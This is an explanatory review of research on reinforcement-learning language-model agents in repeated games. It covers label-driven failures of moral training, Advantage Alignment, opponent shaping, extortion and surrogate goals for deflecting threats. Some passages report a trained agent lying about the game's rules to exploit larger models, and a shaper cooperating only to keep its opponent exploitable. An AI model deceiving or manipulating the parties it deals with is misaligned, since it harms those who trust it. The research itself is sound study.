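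An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat after this training may have learned any of three things. It may have learned a norm of cooperating with partners who cooperated, whatever the options are called. It may have learned a habit of identifying the cooperative option and choosing it regardless of what its partner did. Or it may have learned only an association with tokens, the pieces of text that make up a model's answers, so that it is more likely to choose a particular label or position in the table.

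During training, all three explanations predict nearly the same moves, because action1 always meant cooperating and tit-for-tat usually cooperates with a cooperator. The held-out tests are useful to the extent that the explanations predict different results on them.

Every test used a random opponent, which produces all four situations. For each game, an agent played ten episodes of five rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over five training runs. In the main tests, they also renamed the options action3 (cooperate) and action4 (defect).

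The untrained model can't serve as a baseline because it failed to give legal answers to the table prompts. It still failed when the researchers told it to act as a deontological or utilitarian person, so the experiment can't show whether training works better than prompting. The experiment can only compare the trained agents with each other.

### Four new games

Tennant and colleagues scored the agents by moral regret, the highest moral reward an agent could have earned minus the moral reward it earned. In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest joint payoff is 6. If the agent cooperates and its partner defects, the joint payoff is 4, so the regret is 2. For the penalty reward, the maximum is always 0, so each violation of the norm adds 3 points of regret.

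The new games were the stag hunt, chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, and defective coordination. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. In defective coordination, the players also want to match, but each gets 4 points if both defect and only 1 if both cooperate.

The table shows the joint payoffs, along with the average regret that two simple players would have against a random opponent. Regret here is a share of the game's highest joint payoff.

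| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Regret if always cooperating | Regret if always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17% | 50% |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 31% | 69% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 50% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 88% | 50% |

The joint-payoff agent essentially always cooperated, regardless of the game or its partner's last move. It had the lowest joint-payoff regret in most games but did badly in defective coordination. The trained agents generally did better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the other three games. An agent that always cooperates would have regret in the same order across games, so these differences are little evidence of what the trained agents understood.

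Defective coordination is the only one of the five games that can distinguish concern for joint welfare from a habit of cooperating, and the joint-payoff agent failed that test. In the other four games, always cooperating produces at least as much joint payoff against a random opponent as always defecting.

Tennant and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. Training on the prisoner's dilemma may have biased the agent towards cooperation, or the agent may have been unable to use its partner's previous move. The first is more convincing, because cooperating raised the joint payoff by 2 points in every training round, so the agent never met a case where defecting would have raised it. The second doesn't explain the failure, because a random opponent's last move doesn't predict its next one. In defective coordination, always defecting would have earned the pair an average of 4 points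 a round, against 1 for always cooperating.

The penalty agent almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games. In the slides for their conference talk, Tennant and colleagues conclude that policies based on norms generalize better than those based on consequences. Their measurements fit this conclusion, but the norm was also much easier to carry over because it depends only on the partner's last move and the names of the options, which makes it the same rule in every game. In defective coordination, an agent following the norm must even answer a poor choice with another poor choice, although the option called "defect" could give both players 4 points.

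Low regret on the norm doesn't show whether an agent learned the norm or just a habit of cooperating either, because a constant cooperator never breaks the rule. The joint-payoff agent followed it about as well as the penalty agent did. The penalty agent's responses to defection could help distinguish a norm from a habit, but the paper's statements about them are hard to reconcile. According to the main text, the agent mostly defected after a defection in the test games, which would rule out a simple habit of cooperating. Yet during training it had come to prefer cooperation in general. In the appendix on the prompt without payoffs, it is among the agents that reciprocated cooperation more often than chance, but not among those that reciprocated defection. The reward was zero for both replies to a defector, so training left those replies to chance or to the original model.

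### New, swapped and reordered labels

Changing the labels to action3 and action4 made little difference to the agents' choices, so the agents had not just memorized the strings action1 and action2. But the lower number still meant cooperating and still came first in the table. An agent that had learned to prefer the first option, or the lower number, would pass this test too.

The researchers then restored the original labels but swapped their meanings, so that action2 meant cooperating and action1 meant defecting. The selfish agent now looked very moral because it kept choosing action2, and the agents trained with moral rewards looked worse for the same reason. A learned norm or habit of cooperating should have survived the swap, since the payoff table showed what each option now did. This is the strongest evidence that an association with tokens drove much of the behaviour.

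In a further test, the researchers kept action3 as cooperate and action4 as defect but changed their order in the payoff table. Reversing only the rows or only the columns had little effect. When they reversed both, the selfish agent cooperated about as often as it had defected before, and it appeared more moral than the penalty and joint-payoff agents. Since the labels' meanings hadn't changed, the agents must have been relying partly on position.

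The agents followed familiar labels even though the labels' meaning and place in the table had changed. When the labels were unfamiliar, they relied on the order of the table instead. They did not work out the right choice from the payoffs in either case.

The order in which the two options were listed can't explain these results, because the researchers randomized it throughout. They also trained one selfish agent with action2 as the cooperative option, and it too ended up defecting nearly all the time. This shows that the selfish reward produces defection with either labelling, but not that the agent learned what defection is. The labels kept the same meaning for the whole run, so the agent could succeed by learning to prefer action1.

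### Reworded dilemmas and prompts with no dilemma

The researchers also tested three other versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The first gave the same payoffs in sentences instead of a table and made the other player a friend. The agents chose much as before, which is good evidence that they didn't rely on the table's exact layout. In the second, two flatmates each decided whether to clean (action3) or wait for the other to do it (action4). The third named the prisoner's dilemma and told the model to assume the traditional payoffs. With no numbers in the prompt, the agents' choices moved closer to random, although the selfish agent still leaned towards defection, and the penalty and joint-payoff agents still leaned towards cooperation.

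This last result is hard to interpret because the prompt in the third version doesn't specify whether action3 or action4 means cooperating. An agent that leans towards action3 may be following that label's number or usual role, but it can't be choosing cooperation based on the prompt. The flatmate story is a better test because it describes what each option does, but it again assigned the lower number to cooperation, so it can't separate a habit of cooperating from an association with labels.

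Three more prompts had no payoffs or story. One told the model to choose action3 or action4, another added that it was playing a game, and the last also reported the other player's previous action. When the prompt mentioned a game, most of the trained models answered with one of the two labels more than 80% of the time. Their choices resembled those they had made in the prisoner's dilemma. For instance, after the other player chose action3, the selfish agent tended to answer action4, as if it were exploiting a cooperator.

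Tennant and colleagues consider two explanations. The agents may have applied their values to anything that looks like a game, or they may have matched the new labels to the old ones by their order. The label results favour the second explanation. So do the prompts, because neither action helped or harmed anyone, and moral values therefore gave no reason to prefer one over the other. If the agents did apply their values this broadly, developers would still have a problem, because training on one small game would have changed the model's answers in situations where those values don't apply.

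All the prompts with numerical payoffs, and the one that named the prisoner's dilemma, included a request for the action that would earn the highest score. The penalty and joint-payoff agents cooperated anyway. This doesn't show that they would cooperate when given other selfish instructions, because the same request had appeared in every training prompt and the agents had learned from the moral rewards to ignore it. A fair test would use an instruction to be selfish that the agents had not seen during training.

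### Varying the training prompts

In the slides, Tennant and colleagues propose training on a more diverse set of prompts and games. Some later researchers have changed the training tasks. *Pedagogical Games* reports that training on repeated public goods games transfers to unrelated environments, and *MoralReason* (2025) reports that choices learned through rewards for moral reasoning carry over to unseen scenarios. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained larger models with similar rewards and tested them under hostile role instructions.

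The failures of the two-billion-parameter agents also suggest some easy changes to the original experiment. If the training program shuffled the meanings of the labels and the order of the table from one prompt to the next, the model could not earn a steady reward by favouring one label or position, and would have to use the payoffs. The penalty agent would need a reward that also covers its reply to defectors, as the combined reward does. The joint-payoff agent would need to train on games such as defective coordination, because in this prisoner's dilemma its reward never favours defection.

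## Reinforcement learning against opponents that also learn

Tennant and colleagues' selfish agent defected against tit-for-tat because training scored each round on its own. Training that also counts later rounds could teach a model to cooperate, but Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that models trained this way still became greedy. They credited each move with the payoffs of that round and all later ones, slightly discounted, and had each model play against itself, so that its opponent was learning too.

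The team trained open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from three families (Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma) on three ten-round games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's average payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection, then drifted down towards it. In two bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly rose above the greedy payoff before falling back, while Llama and Gemma started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. Although the training wasn't meant to make the models selfish, rewarding each agent for its own points was enough to undo any cooperative habits their developers had given them.

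### Why both learners end up defecting

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) identified this as a reason why independent learners fail to cooperate in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, which studied much smaller agents. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected total payoff, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' parameters. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. It accounts for the ways its partner already retaliates, but not for what its partner will learn from its play.

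A rough calculation shows how this leads to defection. In the Mila version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 5 points for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. A point in the next round is worth 0.9 of a point now. Suppose your partner usually cooperates, and its next move depends only on your last one. Defecting once gains you 2 points. If it also lowers the probability that your partner cooperates in the next round by q, you lose an average of 0.9 × 3 × q, or 2.7q, points. So cooperating is better only if q is above about 0.74.

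Tit-for-tat easily meets the condition, with a q of 1. A lenient partner that cooperates 95% of the time after cooperation and 45% after defection has a q of 0.5, which is too low, so a learner facing it shifts towards defection. The partner is learning in the same way, so it shifts too. Once both always defect, they have reached a Nash equilibrium.

In LOLA, Foerster and colleagues' solution, agent 1 instead maximizes V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step that agent 2 is about to take to raise its own payoff. That step depends on how agent 1 plays, so agent 1 can choose its play partly to influence what agent 2 learns. LOLA was the first opponent-shaping method, and two agents using it learned to play tit-for-tat. But Piche and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

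Opponent shaping can also be used to exploit an opponent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of agents built on Gemma2-2b-it, the model that Tennant and colleagues used. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 point each per round. The researchers then turned one of them into a shaper, which updated its weights only after its opponent had updated several times, and so learned from its effect on the opponent's learning. The shaper earned 3.96 points per round and its opponent earned 0.10, far less than the opponent could have earned by always defecting. During training, the shaper cooperated just often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped cooperating itself.

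In the stag hunt, the same method raised both players' payoffs from 1.30 to 3.96, because the shaper could earn its highest payoff only by getting its partner to hunt the stag. Whether shaping produces cooperation depends on the payoffs and on whether the other player can shape too.

### Three games

Piche and colleagues called the two options in their prisoner's dilemma A and B and never named the game, since the models had probably read about it. The second game, Split No-Comm, is a negotiation without talk. In each round, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each player, both players can see all the values, and at least one kind is worth more to one player than to the other. They state at the same moment how many of each they want. If the requests fit, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the items go to the players in proportion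 to their requests:

items received = items available × own request ÷ the larger of (items available, both requests added together)

Suppose there are 10 coins, worth 10 points each to Alice and 1 point each to Bob. If Alice asks for all 10 and Bob for none, Alice gets 100 points. If both ask for 10, each receives 10 × 10 ÷ 20 = 5 coins, which gives Alice 50 points and Bob 5. Bob therefore gains 5 points by greedily asking for all the coins, while Alice loses 50.

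Asking for more never brings a player fewer coins, so in a single round both should ask for everything. Over several rounds, each player is sometimes the one who values the coins more, and this creates a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who always leave the coins to whoever values them more average 50 points a round, while two greedy players average 27.5. A greedy player who meets a generous one averages 52.5 and leaves the other with 25. A player therefore gains only 2.5 points a round by exploiting a cooperator, and each loses 22.5 when both are greedy, but ordinary training still ended in mutual greed.

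Trust-and-Split, a game the team invented, uses the coins but hides their value. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends the other one message, which may be a lie, and then both make their requests. After the round, they see each other's hands and requests, so they are likely to discover any lie. The greedy agents produced by ordinary training were honest about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

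### How Advantage Alignment works

To train agents that cooperate without being exploitable, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method developed for small networks (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*). The advantage of a move is how much better an agent does from that point on than it normally would. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if the agent's own advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment also takes into account the partner's advantage and how the agent has fared so far.

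The derivation assumes that the partner wants to maximize its own payoff and chooses an option more often the more that option is worth to it. Say the partner did something in round 3 that helped the agent. The agent would like the partner to do this more often, and the partner will do so if helping leads to good results for itself. The agent should therefore favour later moves that benefit the partner. If the partner's move in round 3 hurt the agent, the agent should favour later moves that make the partner regret it. Adding this up over all past rounds gives the credit that a move receives in training:

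credit = own advantage now + β × γ × partner's advantage now × past record

The past record is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, each multiplied by γ once for every round since. The discount factor γ is just below 1, and β sets the strength of the added term. For example, γ could be 0.9 and β could be 1, and a move such as grabbing coins that the partner values more could give the agent an advantage of +1 and its partner −1.

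| | Own advantages were +2 two rounds ago and +1 last round | Own advantages were −2 two rounds ago and −1 last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Past record** | 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52 | −2.52 |
| **Added term** | 0.9 × (−1) × 2.52 = −2.27 | +2.27 |
| **Total credit** | −1.27 | +3.27 |

Ordinary training would give the grab a credit of +1 in both cases. With the added term, an agent that has been doing well learns not to harm its partner, even though harming it earns points. An agent that has been doing badly gets more than three times the usual credit for the same move, so it learns to punish. If the move had helped the partner, the signs would be reversed, and training would encourage generosity after good rounds and discourage it after bad ones. The agent learns something like tit-for-tat from its own points and its partner's, without a moral rule in the reward.

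The past record is a crude measure of how the partner has behaved, because an agent that did well by cheating its partner also has a positive record. The formula then favours being kind to the victim. Piche and colleagues ran into a second problem when they set β too high. The product of two negative advantages is positive, so agents could increase the added term by making themselves worse off. They therefore used the smallest β that reliably kept agents from learning to be greedy, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in item splitting and 2 in Trust-and-Split.

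Duque and colleagues proved that the added term is zero when both agents play a Nash equilibrium. This stops the method from disturbing a stable outcome, but constant mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term does not move agents away from it if training settles there.

### Comparing games and keeping past selves

The formula needs an estimate of each advantage, which for small agents usually comes from a second network that predicts future payoffs. Such networks often work poorly in language model training. Piche and colleagues instead used a group baseline. They ran several complete games with the same random seed, so that the players received the same hands or item values in each, and compared the results. Suppose an agent earned 400, 300, 300 and 200 points from round 3 onward in four such games. The last three scores average about 267, so the agent's moves in round 3 of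 the first game get an advantage of about +133. Luck in the deal doesn't affect the comparison, because all four games have the same deal. The comparison is still rough, since the games may have gone differently in the first two rounds.

The second addition was a buffer of the agent's earlier versions. An agent that only plays its newest version can become good against that version and lose its ability to play against others, so in half of the training games the opponent was an older copy. This took few extra resources because each copy was only a LoRA adapter on the same base model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Training one agent took 6 to 48 hours on a single GPU, depending on the game.

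The team removed one component at a time to see which mattered. The table gives average points per round in self-play.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Item splitting | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **Without past selves** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **Without the group baseline** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **Without the alignment term** | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

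Only the alignment term was necessary in every game. Without past selves, the agents became greedy in item splitting but did just as well in Trust-and-Split. The group baseline made a large difference only in Trust-and-Split, where free-form messages make results noisier. The baseline couldn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because that game has no element of chance to cancel out.

### Payoffs against different opponents

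In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with themselves and with a program that always cooperated. Against constant defection, they lost the first round and then defected. Their self-play average of 2.96 shows that they usually kept cooperating in the tenth round, since defecting there would have limited them to 2.8. They did so even though every training game had also ended after ten rounds.

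In the bargaining games, the researchers compared the agents with cooperators and greedy players. For item splitting, they programmed both types by hand. For Trust-and-Split, which requires conversation, they trained greedy players to maximize their own points and cooperators to maximize the sum of both players' points. The table shows average points per round. The value for two cooperators in item splitting follows from the rules of the game.

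| Pairing | Item splitting | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Two Advantage Alignment agents** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator** | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment agent and greedy player** | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| **Cooperator and greedy player** | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| **Two cooperators** | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
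| **Two greedy players** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

Against a greedy player, an Advantage Alignment agent gets nearly as much as another greedy player would. The greedy player gains little from facing an Advantage Alignment agent instead of another greedy player. Cooperators do much better among themselves, but greedy players exploit them badly. In Trust-and-Split, cooperators averaged 17.5 points, while a cooperator that claimed the coins whenever it held the winning hand would have averaged 25.

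Like agents with a joint-payoff moral reward, agents trained on summed rewards have no reason to defend their own share. The same result has appeared outside language models. When Duque and colleagues trained small networks on shared rewards in a similar negotiation game, selfishly trained networks exploited them. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that rewarding their shaper with the sum of both payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma moves the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects.

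Piche and colleagues repeated the Advantage Alignment training eight times for each game, and in both bargaining games two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. They attribute this to a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed when generating text and those used in training, after which the agents' language deteriorated. The reported averages include these failed runs, so they understate how well the method did in the other six. If the failed runs earned the greedy payoff, the other six averaged about 119 points out of a possible 127.5 in item splitting, and 46 out of 50 in Trust-and-Split.

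The failed runs may also account for some of the exploitation of cooperators reported for Advantage Alignment agents. If those runs did as well against cooperators in Trust-and-Split as ordinary greedy agents did, the other six runs averaged about 43 points and their partners 44, so they didn't exploit their partners. The same calculation for item splitting gives the agents 131 points and their partners 114, which still indicates some exploitation.

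The team also told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what this meant in each game. That worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model only had to copy a letter, but it didn't produce robust cooperation in the bargaining games. The models were small, and larger ones may need only the prompt.

### Opponents trained to exploit a frozen agent

Tests against fixed programs can miss an agent's weaknesses. A harder test is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent to earn as many points from it as possible. Piche and colleagues first ran this test on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, set to low reasoning effort. The opponent was a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit the larger model, and the gap kept growing.

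It lied about the rules as part of its method. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would say that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to itself and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In its written reasoning, it worked through the arithmetic of the split but did not consider that the other player might be deceiving it. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also on low effort, had the same result after about 150 steps.

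New opponents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, even though the same selfish training had produced mutual greed in self-play. Selfish training treats the other agent as fixed, which is correct when that agent is frozen. The frozen agents punished greed from the start and never learned to give up, so cooperating with them was the most profitable choice. A constant defector can also avoid being exploited, but these agents gave selfish learners a reason to cooperate as well.

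The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is less informative than it looks, because the Advantage Alignment agents had trained on these games, whereas GPT-OSS-120B had not seen Trust-and-Split before and used little reasoning. Still, newer models that reason at length can also lose to a specialist. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model trained on two-party bargaining gained more than twice as much from the deals as GPT-5.4 on high reasoning. Bargaining hard is not the same as betraying a cooperator, but this result suggests that general ability is a weak defence against an opponent trained for one kind of encounter.

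Finding no exploit doesn't prove none exists, and Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee. A stronger model might invent lies that a small one never tried. Piche and colleagues also froze the agents before testing them. An agent that kept learning after deployment could be vulnerable in the way Garcia Segura and colleagues demonstrated, because a patient opponent could gradually change what the agent learns.

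### What the tests held out

On the ladder of tests in the first section, this work goes furthest on new opponents. During training, the agents met only themselves and their past selves. The new opponents were programmed cooperators and defectors, agents trained on their own points or on summed points, and learners trained to exploit the Advantage Alignment agents. The variety was limited, though, because the language models among these opponents were small and mostly shared the agents' base model. The team did not report matches between Advantage Alignment agents and GPT-OSS-120B or people.

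Each game had its own agents, trained with settings specific to that game and tested only on it, so nobody knows whether an agent that learned to reciprocate in the game with coins would also do so in the prisoner's dilemma, let alone in a task without points.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the letter A always meant cooperating, so an agent could play tit-for-tat perfectly by copying its partner's last letter without looking at the payoffs. Swapping the letters would reveal this, as it did with Tennant and colleagues' agents. The bargaining results are harder to explain as a learned response to labels. In six of eight runs of Trust-and-Split, the agents learned to ask for close to 10 coins with the winning hand and close to none with the losing one, so they were responding to the situation. But the team used a single answer format throughout and found that the models' behaviour can change with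 the format.

The prompts for item splitting told the agents to maximize their own points over the whole game, and cooperating with a partner that can retaliate is a good way to do that. The agents may just have become better at pursuing self-interest in repeated games, in which case we would expect them to defect against a partner they will never meet again. Testing them on a one-round version of each game would help show whether they had learned anything beyond that.

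Ordinary training made models from three families greedy, but Advantage Alignment has worked only with Qwen-2.5. In a test on Olmo3 7B Instruct in Trust-and-Split, using settings tuned for Qwen, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

### Seeing the other agent's rewards

Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards throughout training to calculate the partner's advantages, but the trained agent can act without either. In Trust-and-Split, it sees only its own hand and the messages.

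Advantage Alignment beats ordinary training, which uses only the agent's own rewards, because it uses the partner's rewards to decide when to help and when to punish. Access to the partner's rewards is not enough on its own, since greedy players exploited the cooperators trained on summed rewards, which had the same information.

The requirement to observe other agents' rewards is easy to meet in self-play, because the developer runs both sides. It becomes a problem when a company wants its agent to train against another company's agent, whose goals are private, or to keep learning after release. More players also mean more rewards to observe. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated companies and investors facing climate risk with a version of the formula that has one alignment term for every other agent.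 The researchers made climate spending 70 times as effective so that the simulation posed a real dilemma, and these agents then built up more total wealth than ordinary learners. In an actual market, no participant could see everyone else's rewards.

An agent can instead guess what its partner wants by imagining itself in the partner's place. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, built small agents that do this using only their own rewards. Each agent learns a cooperative and a hostile policy, and switches temporarily to the hostile one when its partner's moves repeatedly leave it worse off than expected. Paired with an ordinary selfish learner in the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent raised the pair's total from 2 points a round to 5.99 out of 6. Without the switch, the selfish learner exploited the agent, scoring 3.7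 points to its 0.7. The guess works only if both players have the same options and rank the outcomes in the same way, which negotiators often don't.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used both sides' payoffs to discover a learning rule, but an agent can apply the rule using only its own payoffs and the moves it observes. They computed each update under both labellings of the two actions and averaged the results, so that the names of the actions could not affect what the agent learned. They also tried the rule from the prisoner's dilemma on chicken and the stag hunt without retraining it, which tests whether a learning rule carries over to other games rather than whether a trained policy does.

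The simplest alternative is to keep ordinary reinforcement learning and change the opponents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each model played half its games against another learner and half against simple strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. The models learned to cooperate, but they ended in mutual defection when they played only other learners or were told who their opponent was.

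Weis and colleagues explain this as a chain of events, and they checked each step in turn. Varied opponents force a model to work out whom it is facing and adapt during the game. A model that adapts is open to extortion: an opponent can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two models that have learned to extort play each other, each pushes the other to cooperate more.

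The variety of opponents may explain why this seems to conflict with the Mila result, where agents without the alignment term became greedy even though they played past selves in half of their games. Past selves of agents that are turning greedy are much alike, whereas random strategies include forgiving, vengeful and erratic ones. The obvious next experiment is to train a language model on Trust-and-Split with ordinary rewards and similarly varied opponents. If it learned to reciprocate, developers would not need access to other agents' rewards.

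## Training agents to respond safely to threats

Piche and colleagues' agents protected themselves from greedy partners by withdrawing their cooperation. Withdrawing cooperation is little help to an agent whose rival threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless the agent leaves the market. If the agent gives in, it loses the market and shows that threats work on it. If it refuses, the rival may run the advertisements, which leaves both worse off. Training an agent to cooperate, or even to reciprocate, doesn't determine whether it will give in.

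An agent makes a threat when it says it will harm another agent unless that agent meets a demand, even though carrying out the threat would also harm the threatener. The threatener would therefore rather not follow through. The worst outcomes come when the two sides misjudge each other, so that the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

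A player can also extort without announcing a threat. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma can keep its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of its opponent's gain, whatever the opponent does. With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a player can get three times its opponent's gain by cooperating 60% of the time after the opponent cooperates and never after it defects. The table shows average points per round.

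| Opponent's play | Extorter earns | Opponent earns | Surpluses over 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 and 0.8 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 and 0.4 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each time the opponent cooperates, it gives up 1 point in that round but gains an average of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points in the next. It therefore scores highest by cooperating every time, although the extorter takes three quarters of the joint gain. To gain χ (chi) times as much as the opponent, the extorter cooperates with probability (χ + 3) ÷ (3χ + 1) after the opponent cooperates. When χ is 1, this probability is 1 and the strategy is tit-for-tat.

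A tit-for-tat player doesn't accept the extorter's terms. It copies each defection until both players defect for good and neither has any surplus. So the victim, like the target of a threat, can either give in or refuse and leave both sides with less.

Explicit threats can do much more damage, though. The extorter can punish only by defecting, which also earns it an extra point in that round, and it can't push a constant defector below the payoff for mutual defection. Someone who carries out an explicit threat loses something by doing so, and the victim may end up far worse off than if the two had never met.

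### Deflecting a threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) uses the advertising example to explain one remedy. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent, and his rival Alice wants him out of the market. Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal of caring as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. That threat costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob is unharmed.

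To see who gains, suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $500 and earn Alice $500, and that the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost business. Suppose also that Bob's agent gives in 70% of the time, and that Alice always carries out her threat when the agent doesn't give in.

| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens to advertise** | 0.7 × $500 − 0.3 × $100 = $320 | 0.7 × $500 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $650 |
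| **Alice threatens to burn money** | $320 | 0.7 × $500 = $350 |

Bob's loss falls by almost half, and Alice is no worse off. Bob still often loses the market, because a surrogate goal removes only the harm from threats that fail.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and decides to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal won't interfere with ordinary life. Preventing murder would be a bad choice of goal, since a death threat would target both it and the original goal. Baumann also suggests making larger spheres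 count as worse, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives simulated conflict as another example. Two sides bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Neither method changes how much the two sides demand or requires them to agree on what a fair deal would be.

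### Never giving in

Refusing every threat is a simpler policy than using a surrogate goal. If Alice knows about the policy and believes Bob's agent will follow it, threatening the agent is a waste of money. Bob then keeps both his market and his reputation, which is a better result than a surrogate goal can achieve.

Never giving in is much worse when deterrence fails. In the example, Bob loses $1,000 each time Alice threatens to advertise anyway and follows through. Even if an agent with a surrogate goal always attracts a threat, never giving in is better for Bob than a surrogate goal only if Alice makes and executes her threat in fewer than 35% of encounters. If the advertisements would do $100,000 of damage, all else equal, that limit would fall to 0.35%. The case for a surrogate goal is therefore strongest when a single executed threat would be catastrophic.

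Baumann adds that a policy that makes threateners worse off may give them a reason to punish whoever adopts it. They would aim the punishment at what the target originally cared about, since only that could deter someone who hasn't yet changed their goals. He doesn't consider this objection decisive and thinks a strong commitment to refuse might still be valuable. The two policies can also be combined, and Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first so that it deflects any punishment for refusing.

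Oesterheld and colleagues mention a mixed policy, in which the agent gives in less often to threats against the original goal than to threats against the surrogate. This would give Alice a reason to threaten the surrogate instead, whereas she is indifferent if the agent cares equally about both. But if she ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob has changed how his agent responds to a real threat. In the experiments below, the agent is meant to care equally about both, partly because this is harder to implement.

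### Credibility and the threatener's incentives

A surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent has it. If she thinks the agent wouldn't mind her burning her money, she will threaten to advertise instead. Baumann argues that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, because the agent still cares about its original goal and responds as before. Pretending to have the surrogate goal is riskier, since Alice may notice the pretense.

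Once the agent really cares about burned money, it has a reason to hide this, because publicity invites threats. It may even want to drop the goal or protect it with another surrogate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently thought of a similar idea, considers this instability a fatal flaw. Baumann would address it by having the agent commit to keeping the new goal and announce the change before making it. This may be easier for AI systems than for people, because developers could build in the goal from the start and a threatener might be able to check it by running a faithful simulation of the agent.

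Another approach uses promises that others can check afterwards. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on such promises, including "disarmament", a promise not to take certain actions.

When the surrogate goal isn't perfectly credible, the target can offer the threatener a small discount to compensate for the risk that the surrogate threat won't work. In DiGiovanni's formulation, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat that costs $100 to execute as to an ordinary threat that costs α × $100. With α = 1.05, for example, a surrogate threat to burn $100 is as persuasive as an ordinary threat to spend $105 on advertisements. An agent can adopt this pattern of concessions without changing its preferences more broadly.

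Too large a discount would encourage extortion by making it more profitable. Baumann therefore wants the change to be as close to neutral for the threatener as possible. This is difficult because threats vary in cost and legality. For example, death threats are illegal but making a platinum sphere is legal, and better mining could make platinum cheap. Baumann also lists private information as an obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, because in most settings at least one side doesn't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

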